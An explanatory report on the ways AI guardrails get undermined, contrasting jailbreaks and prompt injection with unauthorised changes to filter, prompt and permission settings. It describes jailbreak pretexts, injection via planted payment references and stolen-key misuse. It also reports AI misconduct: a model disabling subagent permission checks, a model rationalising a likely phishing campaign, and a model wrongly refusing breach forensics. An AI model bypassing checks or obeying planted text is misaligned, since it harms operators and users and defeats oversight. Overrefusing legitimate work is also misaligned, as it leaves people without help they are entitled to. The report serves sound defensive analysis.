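# Tampering with the guardrail settings of language-model systems, compared with jailbreaks and prompt injection

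## What are guardrails made of, and where are their settings kept?

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. Companies that offer one to the public surround it with guardrails, which are rules, filters, classifiers and permissions outside the model that limit what the whole system says or does. The stored settings that define them (system prompts, filter thresholds, blocked topics, rule files, tool permissions, logging options) make up the guardrail configuration. Jailbreaks and prompt injection try to get past the guardrails with text that the model or a filter handles wrongly. Configuration tampering means changing the settings without authority, after which the guardrail no longer works as its owner intended, whatever anyone writes.

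### One request through a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant for its customers. It rents the model from a provider and builds the rest from its own code and a cloud company's services. A customer writes that the bank charged her a £25 fee for a card she had already cancelled, and asks for a refund.

Her message goes first to an input filter. This content filter is a separate classifier that scores text for things like threats or requests for help with fraud, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. The threshold is a number in a settings record, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering it blocks more abuse but also more messages from honest customers. At 1, the filter still scores messages but blocks none of them.

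The complaint about the fee passes. The bank's application now puts the system prompt in front of it: a page or so of standing instructions telling the model to discuss only the bank's products, to keep quiet about other people's accounts and to offer refunds only for fees on a published list. The customer does not see this page. The model receives it together with her message as one run of text, so the bank's rules reach the model in the same form as the customer's words. (With an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, a small program shipped with the model does the joining. Its name is the chat template.)

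Training also makes the model tend to decline harmful requests, so it would probably refuse to write a phishing email even with an empty system prompt. Because this tendency is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, it is not a guardrail in the sense used here, and nobody at the bank can edit it.

To repay the fee, the model calls one tool to look up the account and another to issue the refund. A language model that can call tools over several steps is called an agent. Before each call, the application checks the tool permissions, which allow the assistant to read the logged-in customer's account and refund up to £50, but not to change an address. An approval setting specifies which actions need a person's consent, in this case any refund above £30, so the £25 refund goes through without it. Ordinary code makes these checks, so it would still block a £5,000 refund even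 if a customer persuaded the model that the bank owed her that amount.

An output filter then scores the draft reply and masks any card numbers before the reply goes to the customer. A log records the message, the filter scores, the tool calls and the reply. The log's settings determine what an investigator can see afterwards, although the log itself doesn't block anything.

| Part | What its settings contain | Where they sit | Who can normally write to them |
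|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Threshold, harm categories, blocked topics | Cloud service, behind a web console | Cloud administrators and the bank's deployment software |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Code repository, or a database table | Developers after a colleague's review; for the table, anyone with write access |
| Model with trained refusals | Nothing that the bank can set | Weights on the provider's servers | The provider, through training |
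| Tool permissions and approval setting | Allowed tools, limits, actions that need consent | Configuration file on the application's server | Developers and server administrators |
| Output filter | Threshold, patterns to mask | The same cloud service as the input filter | The same people and software |
| Log | What to record, how long to keep it, whom to alert | Cloud logging service | Cloud administrators and the security team |

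The bank's arrangement is one of many. Product staff may want to reword the system prompt without waiting for a software release, so it can move from the repository to a database, and a change that used to need two people may then need one. Agents often keep many settings together in configuration files. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a catalogue of attacks. Its entry *AI Agent Configuration* lists tools, credentials for outside services, system prompts and behavioural settings among the contents of these files. Another entry, *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, names both dashboards and files as places to find such settings. On a programmer's laptop the file is local, so the programmer can edit it, and so can a coding agent with a file editor, unless something stops it.

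A correct file also doesn't prove that the running system uses it. Attestation addresses part of this problem by providing a signed statement from protected hardware that identifies exactly which code is running.

### Control plane, data plane and the attacks on each

Engineers divide a system like the bank's into two planes. The data plane is the path that ordinary requests and responses take, from the customer's message through the filters, model and tools to the reply. The control plane is the set of interfaces administrators use to create, change and delete settings: the web console, the repository and the database's administration tool. Every customer can send messages through the data plane, but none should be able to reach the control plane.

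A jailbreak is input on the data plane that a user uses to get a model to produce what its training or guardrails should prevent. For example, a customer gives a harmless-looking pretext for requesting a phishing email, and the assistant writes the email.

In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its operator or user. In the direct form, the user types the instructions, for instance telling the assistant to disregard the bank's list of refundable fees. In the indirect form, a third party plants them in a document, web page or tool result. For example, a fraudster could send the customer a penny and write an instruction in the payment reference. When she later asks a routine question about her statement, the assistant reads the reference, and the model may act on the instruction. She may not notice that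 anything has happened.

Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap considerably. The term "jailbreak" refers to getting a forbidden result, while "injection" refers to whose instructions the model follows. Both are prompt-level attacks, meaning that the attacker uses only text or other content that the model reads. The same wording can fail on one attempt and work on the next, so researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

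Configuration tampering is an unauthorised change to the guardrail configuration. For example, someone might set the bank's filter threshold to 1, delete a line of the system prompt, remove the approval setting or switch off the log. An outsider with a stolen login, an employee or a manipulated agent can do this. The messages that follow may be ordinary. The change affects every conversation that uses the setting until someone restores the old value.

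The system prompt is hard to classify because it is both a stored setting and text that the model reads. The same instruction could appear word for word in a payment reference or in the stored system prompt. Whether adding it counts as tampering depends on who is supposed to be able to write there. Anyone who sends a payment can write a payment reference, but only the bank's staff should be able to change the system prompt. An administrator who has authority to set the filter's threshold but sets it badly by mistake has misconfigured the filter, not tampered with it. Some attacks combine prompt injection with configuration tampering, as when a planted instruction leads an agent to rewrite its own permissions file.

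### One model with two levels of safeguards

Guardrails can come off while the model stays the same. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released one model as two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

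The same document describes the separate layers. Classifiers do the blocking in Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 still has trained refusals, and it turned down malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests about as often as recent Claude models did. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors, but handled them better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

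Anthropic is inconsistent about how much protection Mythos 5.1 has left. It refers to "more permissive safeguards" in the summary, but writes in the introduction to the evaluations that the model "has no safeguards". The first description fits the product better, since customers get relaxed safeguards in particular domains. The second can hardly mean that the model refuses nothing, given the test results.

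In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 "with the safeguards lifted in some areas", and it followed with a 5.2 pair in November. When Fable 5.2's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers if the request is about cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it is about biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

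Customers control some of the settings around these models. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, tells companies that connect through the programming interface to configure the switch to another model themselves. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, but eligible customers can arrange for no retention, and Anthropic plans a version in which the monitored prompts and responses stay on the customer's infrastructure. The page also announces an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards, meant to reduce false alarms, so Anthropic adjusts these safeguards on models already in use.

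The case shows that a public product and a restricted one can differ only in settings and access, with no retraining. It doesn't show how easily an outsider could do the same, because all of this was authorised and Anthropic made the changes on systems it controls.

One finding in the system card is a borderline case of tampering. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 launching subagents (further agents that do part of a job) with permission checks disabled. This and related workarounds made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model used them to finish the user's task. No attacker had manipulated the model, but the permission checks it bypassed are ones an attacker would want to disable.

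### How MITRE ATLAS sorts these attacks

MITRE's catalogue is ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general, and intends the two to complement each other. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly and that a project with 16 companies helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

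MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) distinguishes tactics, which are an attacker's aims at some stage of an attack (getting in, staying in, avoiding detection), from techniques, which are the means. It labels the maturity of techniques as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. The July 2026 release lists prompt injection as technique AML.T0051 and labels it Realized. The technique has direct and indirect forms, much as defined above, and a "triggered" form, in which an event in the victim's environment activates the planted instruction.

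One attack can involve several techniques. In a case study in the same release, researchers placed instructions in material on the code-hosting site GitHub that a Claude coding agent would read. MITRE classifies the agent's acceptance of those instructions as indirect prompt injection. The next step, in which the wording overcame the model's tendency to withhold a secret key, counts as a jailbreak.

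MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* entry (AML.T0054) defines the term more broadly than everyday usage does. It includes adversarial prompting but also "modifying model weights or safety mechanisms", and it lists removing guardrails among the methods open to someone with full access to the model. Under this definition, a customer who persuades the bank's assistant to break its rules and an intruder who deletes the assistant's filter have both performed a jailbreak.

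MITRE has had a separate entry for changes to an agent's settings, AML.T0081 (*Modify AI Agent Configuration*), since September 2025. It covers altered system prompts, replaced knowledge sources, changed tool settings and disabled human oversight. MITRE stresses that such changes persist beyond a single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. It labels the technique Demonstrated, one step below its label for prompt injection.

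The entry covers only some configuration tampering. MITRE lists it only for agentic AI, so loosening a filter in front of a chatbot without tools fits better under the jailbreak entry's clause on safety mechanisms. Using an administrator's stolen browser session to alter an agent's settings also falls under a technique for stolen session cookies. MITRE lists lasting changes to what an agent remembers separately, under *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. Here, these changes count as prompt-level attacks when they are made through content the model reads, even though their effects persist.

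From here on, "jailbreak" means only an attack through input, and "configuration tampering" means any unauthorised change to stored settings, whether or not the system is an agent. The distinction is useful because the two require different investigations and repairs. If the bank's assistant starts giving forbidden answers because of a jailbreak, the evidence should be in the conversation, and the repair is a better filter or a better-trained model. If someone has changed the threshold, the conversation may show nothing unusual. The bank then has to check its cloud service's change history, find out whose login made the change, and restore the old value. If an incident report uses only the word "jailbreak", in ATLAS's wide sense, the bank can't tell which investigation to start.

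The narrower usage leaves out one attack, retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing. This changes the model's weights, so it is neither a prompt-level attack nor a change to the guardrail configuration, though ATLAS would classify it as a jailbreak.

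## What access does each kind of attack need?

A prompt-level attack needs only a way to get content into the model's input, while configuration tampering needs permission to write to a stored setting. An attacker might start from any of eight positions. These can be ranked only roughly from least to most privileged, because some give access to separate parts of the system.

### Eight positions around the bank's assistant

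A jailbreak requires only the ability to type to the assistant, which every customer has. A customer can try to persuade the model to write a phishing email or refund a fee that isn't on the published list. The £50 refund limit still holds, and nothing she types changes a stored setting. If she succeeds, the forbidden answer appears only in her own conversation.

Someone who plants content doesn't need to be a customer. The fraudster with the payment reference never talks to the assistant and may not see its answer, but the model reads his words during another person's session, when it has access to her account. If the model follows them, it can look up her balance and make refunds of up to £30 without anyone's consent. It still can't exceed the assistant's tool permissions.

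Anyone with write access to the project's files can change parts of the guardrail configuration. Developers have this access, as do outsiders with a developer's login and coding agents on a developer's laptop. An edit to the system prompt in the repository takes effect with the next release if it passes review. The filter's threshold is stored in the cloud service, so write access to the files isn't enough to change it unless the bank's deployment software copies it from a file in the repository.

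An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each request to show which of the provider's customers it belongs to. A thief who has the bank's key can send the provider requests from outside the bank's application, at the bank's expense. These requests don't include the bank's system prompt, and they skip the input filter if the application calls that filter. The thief gets no customer data, because the account and refund tools run inside the bank's application under other credentials. The bank's customers notice nothing, because their assistant keeps all its guardrails.

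If the bank has moved its system prompt into the application's database, an attacker with write access to that database can change the instructions by altering one row. An outsider could get this access through a flaw in the bank's website that has nothing to do with the model. The intruder could then instruct the model to be generous with refunds, but the £50 limit holds as long as it is stored in a separate file on the application's server.

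A cloud administrator can set the filter's threshold to 1, delete the filter or switch off the log. Some administrator roles also allow copying keys or giving other people access. The model's trained refusals remain, as do any limits the provider enforces on all customers.

A distributor of software libraries can attack the bank without logging in, because the bank's application uses libraries that other people wrote. Library code runs with the application's permissions, so a malicious version could skip the call to the filter or treat every refund as approved. The distributor can't easily choose who installs the library, and can't use the cloud console unless the application holds credentials for it. A doctored model file wouldn't affect the bank, because the bank rents its model.

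Insiders start with the access the bank gave them, which depends on their job. A branch employee may be no better placed to attack the system than a customer. An engineer who manages both the filter and the log can loosen the filter and switch off the log, which is a reason to have different people manage them.

### Where NIST's categories fit

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists four capabilities that someone attacking a generative system may have.

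Query access means being able to submit inputs, and both the customer and the key thief have it. Some callers can also adjust how randomly the model picks its words, or see the probabilities behind them. The thief probably has more of this access than a customer with a chat box. Resource control means being able to modify documents, web pages or other material that the model will read, as the fraudster does with his payment reference. Training data control means being able to insert or alter training examples, and model control means being able to alter the model's parameters. A distributor of doctored models could use either.

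None of the four categories covers write access to guardrail settings, which the intruder in the database and the cloud administrator both have. The closest match is source code control, which includes changes to third-party libraries, but Vassilev and colleagues list it only for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. They count system prompts among the restrictions that an attacker may want to circumvent, but in the prompt injections they describe, the attacker overrides the prompt through the model's input and does not change the stored copy.

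The taxonomy omits this because it covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, while someone who deletes a filter exploits an ordinary login. That boundary seems reasonable, and the same document also advises organisations to look at software, networks and storage. But a bank that treated the four capabilities as a full list of what attackers can use would leave its own web console out of the assessment.

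### Permission to call and permission to administer

The bank's application calls the model all day, so the key it uses is stored on several servers, in developers' test scripts and sometimes, by accident, in published code. The filter's settings may change only a few times a year. A credential that exists in many copies is more likely to leak, so it should have as few permissions as possible.

If the bank's key only allows calls to the model, a thief can misuse the model at the bank's expense until the bank replaces the key. If the key also allows changes to the filter, the thief can loosen the filter's threshold for every customer, and that change stays in place even after the bank replaces the key.

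Cloud companies let customers separate the two permissions, but the defaults differ by company. The table compares roles on Microsoft's Azure cloud with policies for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models.

| Role or policy | Call models | Create custom content filters |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, OpenAI User | Yes | No |
| Azure, OpenAI Contributor | Yes | No |
| Azure, Cognitive Services Contributor | Through the web test page, or with a copied key | Yes |
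| Bedrock, default policy for long-term keys made in the console | Yes | Yes |
| Bedrock, a narrower policy that AWS gives as an example | One named model | No |

The Azure rows come from Microsoft's documentation for the classic version of its Foundry portal. The Cognitive Services Contributor role also lets its holder view and copy API keys, so an intruder who gets this role has both kinds of access.

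AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* (2026) classifies calling a model as a "Read" permission and deleting a guardrail as a "Write" permission, so a customer can grant one without the other. According to AWS's *Modify permissions for long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys*, a long-term key made in the web console has a ready-made policy, *AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess*, attached by default. The April 2026 version of that policy permits calling models and creating, updating and deleting guardrails. It does not grant permission to delete the settings for logging model calls or a guardrail configuration that the customer enforces across a whole account.

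The policy governs the user account behind the key, but Bedrock may not accept the key itself for each of those operations. A customer should test this before relying on it. Switching to the narrower policy is safer. Short-term keys also need care, because they use the credentials of the session that created them. An administrator's short-term key would presumably carry an administrator's permissions, and AWS warns that a company can block the use of such keys but not their creation.

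A key that can't change the filter may still let its holder call the model without it. According to SUDO Consultants' post *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Announces IAM Policy-Based Enforcement to Deliver Safe AI Interactions*, the use of a Bedrock guardrail once depended mainly on the customer's application code. AWS now lists a condition that permits calls to a model only if they use a named guardrail. With that condition in place, a thief who has the key should also have to send requests through the bank's filter.

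### Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 concerns stolen keys that let the holder call a model. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group used customers' API keys for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models, to generate thousands of harmful images. Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024, sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia that December, and named four defendants the following February.

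Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted them and sold access, and users, who made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. This blog post describes the keys as credentials exposed in public sources, but the complaint says Microsoft doesn't know precisely how the group obtained all of them.

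Users ran a program that sent their requests through a relay server, which attached stolen keys to make the requests look like those of real customers. Azure normally rewrites image prompts to make them safer before they reach the model, and Microsoft alleges that the program was designed to prevent this. The program also reported when the service rejected a prompt for its content. According to Microsoft, these features helped the group work out how to get round the filters.

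On Microsoft's account, the group evaded the guardrails without changing their configuration. Microsoft writes that the group's members "altered the capabilities of these services", which sounds like tampering, but its detailed allegations concern manipulated requests and redirected traffic. It never alleges that anyone changed a customer's stored filter settings, and its complaint explains that API keys serve requests on the data plane. These are one party's allegations, and Microsoft may have missed a change or chosen not to mention it.

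Azure customers can adjust their filters, though only those Microsoft has approved get full control. A thief with an approved customer's key would also get any looser settings that customer had chosen, without tampering with anything. Microsoft doesn't allege that this happened here.

The traces in such a case are mostly in the requests. By default, Azure stores prompts and generated content for up to 30 days and labels images with data identifying the service that made them, although the group's software could strip that label. Microsoft invalidated and replaced the customers' credentials and obtained a court order to seize a website. *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, by Microsoft lawyer Steven Masada, adds that the company put countermeasures in place and strengthened its safeguards. Neither Masada nor the complaint mentions restoring a customer's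 settings, a step one would expect after tampering.

### Comparing the effort

Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the first success comes on attempt k is (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p, and the average of k is 1/p. If p is 5%, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average, but the number varies widely. About half of attackers would succeed within 14 attempts, while 36% would still have failed after 20, and a 95% chance of success requires 59 attempts. If every new request needs its own search, m requests take m/p attempts on average, so 100 forbidden answers would take an average of 2,000 attempts.

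To tamper with the settings, an attacker must first get the necessary privilege, which takes work equal to C jailbreak attempts but is done only once. If each request then succeeds at the first attempt, m requests take C + m attempts' worth of work. Jailbreaking takes m/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, so tampering takes less work when m is greater than C/(1/p − 1). For example, suppose that stealing an administrator's login takes as much work as 1,900 jailbreak attempts (an invented figure). If p is 5%, tampering takes less work for more than 100 requests.

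A jailbreak makes more sense than tampering for someone who wants one phishing email. Tampering suits an attacker who wants many forbidden answers or wants to change what other people receive. A jailbreak in the attacker's own conversation can't change what others receive.

The calculation fails most clearly when one jailbreak works on many requests. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks universal, and they call an attack transferable if it also works on models other than the one it was found on. An attacker can therefore search for a jailbreak on a downloaded model and try it on the bank's model. The search is then a one-time effort, much like C, and the result keeps working until someone blocks it. Vassilev and colleagues also describe automated searches in which one model writes jailbreaks and another judges the results, with no human involved, so 20 attempts may take very little effort.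 Similarly, one web page with planted content may reach many people's assistants.

Attempts are rarely independent. An attacker learns from refusals, as Storm-2139 allegedly did from the reports of blocked prompts, so later attempts may succeed more often. But Microsoft's abuse monitoring takes into account the frequency and severity of harmful content in a customer's requests, and Microsoft can suspend access, so an attacker may lose access before succeeding. An average success rate can also mislead. If half the requests have a 9% chance per attempt and half have 1%, the average is 5%, but the attacker needs an average of about 56 attempts per request, compared with 20 if every request had a 5% chance.

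The estimate for tampering assumes that the change lasts. If the bank's deployment software reapplies the approved settings every night, the attacker has to repeat the change every day. The estimate also assumes that the altered setting was the main obstacle. The model may still refuse after the filter is removed, so each attempt succeeds with probability q instead of always. Tampering is then worthwhile only if m × (1/p − 1/q) is greater than C. If the model's trained refusals, rather than the filter, were blocking most attempts, q is barely higher than p and tampering gains the attacker almost nothing. For an engineer who already manages the filter, however, C is close to zero, so even a small improvement is worthwhile from the first request.

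## What do jailbreaks and prompt injection achieve, and which defences hold against them?

A model declines harmful requests because its training made it likely to refuse requests that resemble the training examples, not because it checks messages against a list of forbidden topics. It is less likely to refuse a harmful request phrased in a way that the training covered poorly. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies of prompt security, describes the usual methods. Attackers disguise the wording, split a request into harmless-looking parts, hide its purpose inside a story or an academic question, or approach the subject gradually over several messages.

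Prompt injection also works because the system prompt, the customer's question and the fraudster's payment reference reach the model in one stream of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give the system prompt more weight, but this only makes the model more likely to obey the right part. Hong and colleagues list the lack of any mechanism for separating trusted from untrusted instructions as a basic vulnerability of language models.

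Content filters have a similar weakness because they too must judge what a text means. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example of a request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use. A historian, a cryptography student or a thief could have written it, and the words alone may not show which.

### What a successful attack changes

A jailbreak leaves the bank's settings and other customers' conversations as they were, and the log still records it, but some effects can outlast the conversation. For example, a filter that checks the assistant's reply can't reverse a refund the assistant has already paid. Some assistants also keep a memory, a set of notes that the software adds to the input of later conversations. An instruction planted in those notes can influence every later session until someone deletes it, including those of other people who share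 the memory. A prompt injection can also have a lasting effect by leading an agent to change its own settings, at which point the attack becomes configuration tampering.

When a jailbreak gets a model to answer a forbidden question, the answer may be poor. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested this at Anthropic with two jailbreaks that break a request into fragments and disguise the reply. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under the other. The gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that a determined attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

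Hong and colleagues found that rewriting a harmful request turned a harmful answer into a harmless one in 20.3% of cases on five small open-weight models, often because the model couldn't understand the rewritten version. The figure for six hosted models was 4.2%. One of the small models, Ministral-8B, answered 55.2% of harmful requests when asked directly but only 24.8% on average under attack. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is too weak to follow an attack that a stronger model might follow.

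### Attackers' own prompt logs

Many real attackers seem to need far less elaborate methods than some laboratory attacks use. In August 2026, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by the network company Cisco's threat research group Talos, described prompts that such attackers had typed. Talos collected them from the histories that coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex leave on the computers where they run. It found no sophisticated encoding. Often the attacker claimed to own the target system, or described the work as a hacking contest or as part of a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Others divided a task among many sessions or agents so that no single request looked like an attack.

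In one case, an operator wanted to send messages to tens of millions of addresses, and the model first described the plan as close to phishing. It reversed that assessment when the operator claimed, without proof, that the recipients were former users of his service. It also invented an innocent explanation for database names that suggested the addresses came from elsewhere.

The logs also contain refusals. In one operation, the model declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation and refused to produce a form for stealing passwords. A model objected repeatedly to helping a man build a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had written the basic tool. Another attacker met a refusal and switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection, and most of its cases support that.

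This sample can't be used to estimate a success rate, though. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed these files online by accident, so the sample misses more careful attackers. Some of the people in the logs also appear to be legitimate security researchers, and refusing their requests would have been a mistake.

A true claim to own a server and a false one can have identical wording, so no defence based on text alone can reliably tell them apart, even with better training or a better filter. A company has to check the claim outside the conversation, as Anthropic does when it vets customers for Mythos 5.1.

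Some of the attackers tried to get approval in advance by writing it into memories and instruction files. One kept a permissions file with 121 pre-approved command patterns. He was configuring his own coding agent, so this wasn't tampering, but it shows that whoever controls an agent's approval setting can remove most of the points at which anyone would object.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented defence against jailbreaks is a set of content filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

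Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in that arrangement. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it, or ask for the answer in coded language that was hard to interpret from the output alone. Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with its prompt while the model is still generating the reply.

This worked better but used 50% more computing than the old pair, so they split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can flag many harmless exchanges because a false alarm only leads to a second check.

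In the final version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe. While a model produces text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and the probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds the results into a score. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little work. On a mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training they average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't condemn a whole reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the final score is

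0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Anthropic tested each version by offering people bounties for successful attacks. The attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many marking criteria as an unprotected model's answer did. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions, and a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on all eight.

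| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty tests | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

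The final system is clearly much cheaper to run than the previous version, but its gain in security is less certain because the tests found so few vulnerabilities. If it were only as strong as the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 independent attempts would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the old pair's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The questions, the bounties and the model behind the classifiers also changed between some of the tests.

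Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final system, but one may still exist. The bounty tests found none in the two-stage system either, yet experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, which is good evidence that breaking it takes skill and time. But Anthropic tested its own product, and only on weapons questions. A bank that wanted similar protection against improper refunds would have to write its own rules, train on them and test the result.

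The final system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of requests wrongly refused is lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original classifiers. However, their own rebuilt version of those classifiers refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer systems refused less than the final one, so the reduction in refusals is smaller than that comparison suggests.

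Even a rare wrong refusal can do harm. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* recounts that when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was breached in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data. This delayed the response to the attack.

### Cheaper defences and what they cost

Many operators can't train classifiers on this scale and use simpler defences. Hong and colleagues tested nine of them in one framework, with 20 attacks on 11 models and 100 harmful requests. They used only single messages, and an automated judge decided which answers were harmful. They also gave the protected models harmless tasks. The table covers five defences on six hosted models and one, PrimeGuard, on five open-weight models, with changes in percentage points.

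| Defence | Attack success without → with it | Change in accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions | Change in refusals of harmless open-ended requests | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output word filter | 26.5% → 2.7% | −60.6 | +29.5 | 9.1 |
| Back-translation: reconstructs the prompt from the reply | 26.5% → 4.6% | −78.5 | +2.6 | 15.1 |
| Input word filter | 26.6% → 9.9% | −69.0 | +35.9 | 5.6 |
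| JailGuard: compares replies to altered copies of the prompt | 26.6% → 16.5% | −18.2 | +26.4 | 79.9 |
| SmoothLLM: answers randomly altered copies | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 | +0.4 | 104.4 |
| PrimeGuard: assesses intent and risk first | 37.9% → 6.9% | −4.0 | +2.3 | 23.7 |

The output word filter stops most attacks but makes the assistant nearly useless, because it replaces any reply containing a listed phrase with a standard refusal, whatever the reply is about. Back-translation adds few refusals, but the model often answers a different question from the one asked, so an operator who counted only refusals would miss the problem.

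PrimeGuard has the best balance in the table, but it lowers performance more than the multiple-choice results suggest. On one set of open-ended tasks with several requirements each, the score fell by 11.7 points. The version tested also needs access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents its model couldn't simply install it.

The 2.7% in this table isn't comparable with Anthropic's results, so it doesn't show that word filters are nearly as good. Hong and colleagues used public attacks and general harmful requests, while Anthropic's testers kept searching for weaknesses in one system. The word filters are also deliberately basic, so trained classifiers may not share their serious drawbacks.

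Adding safety instructions to the prompt can backfire. One method that optimises such instructions raised the rate of harmful answers from 37.9% to 41.2% according to the main judge, though another judge's ratings showed no clear effect. Measurements of attack success generally depend heavily on the judge. Hong and colleagues gave one judge the same saved answers twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the attacker's rewritten version, and the share it rated harmful differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

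Averages across attacks also hide weak spots. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers in only 4.7% of attacked cases on average, but one automated search method reached 41.8%, and a real attacker would use the method that works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (late 2025) reported that attacks adapted to each defence bypassed published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

### Keeping planted text away from the tools

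An operator can defend against prompt injection without having to recognise the attack, by using software that keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. A well-known example is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as using two models, or one model in two roles. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. It never receives the contents of the documents or messages that the program will fetch. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs to summarise or interpret the fetched contents, it passes them to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

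Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to refund any duplicate fee on last month's statement. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the statement, has the quarantined model look for a duplicate, and calls the refund tool if that model reports one. The fraudster's payment reference reaches only the quarantined model. It may cause that model to report a duplicate that doesn't exist, and the program would then refund it. But the payment reference can't add a step to the program, such as sending the customer's balance to someone else.

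CaMeL deals with false values by labelling every value with its source and who may read it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), before each tool call the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call. The bank could write a policy that denies any refund whose amount comes from a payment reference. These policies are part of the guardrail configuration, so CaMeL protects the bank only as long as nobody rewrites them.

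*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original single-agent setting, stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted instructions, while agents did the tasks about as well as before. Peters-Gill and colleagues then extended AgentDojo to groups of agents to test whether CaMeL still works when agents give each other tasks. Across five models, injections succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent used it separately.

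The remaining weakness is in how agents pass requests to one another. In one demonstration, three agents were all using CaMeL correctly. The first fetched data on job applicants from a database that contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent passed a summary to a third agent that sends messages. The third agent treated everything it received as coming from its user, including the planted instruction, and sent the data to an outside address as well as to the intended colleague. Peters-Gill and colleagues also argue formally that, under mild assumptions, any group of agents using CaMeL has this gap if it has a tool that returns untrusted data.

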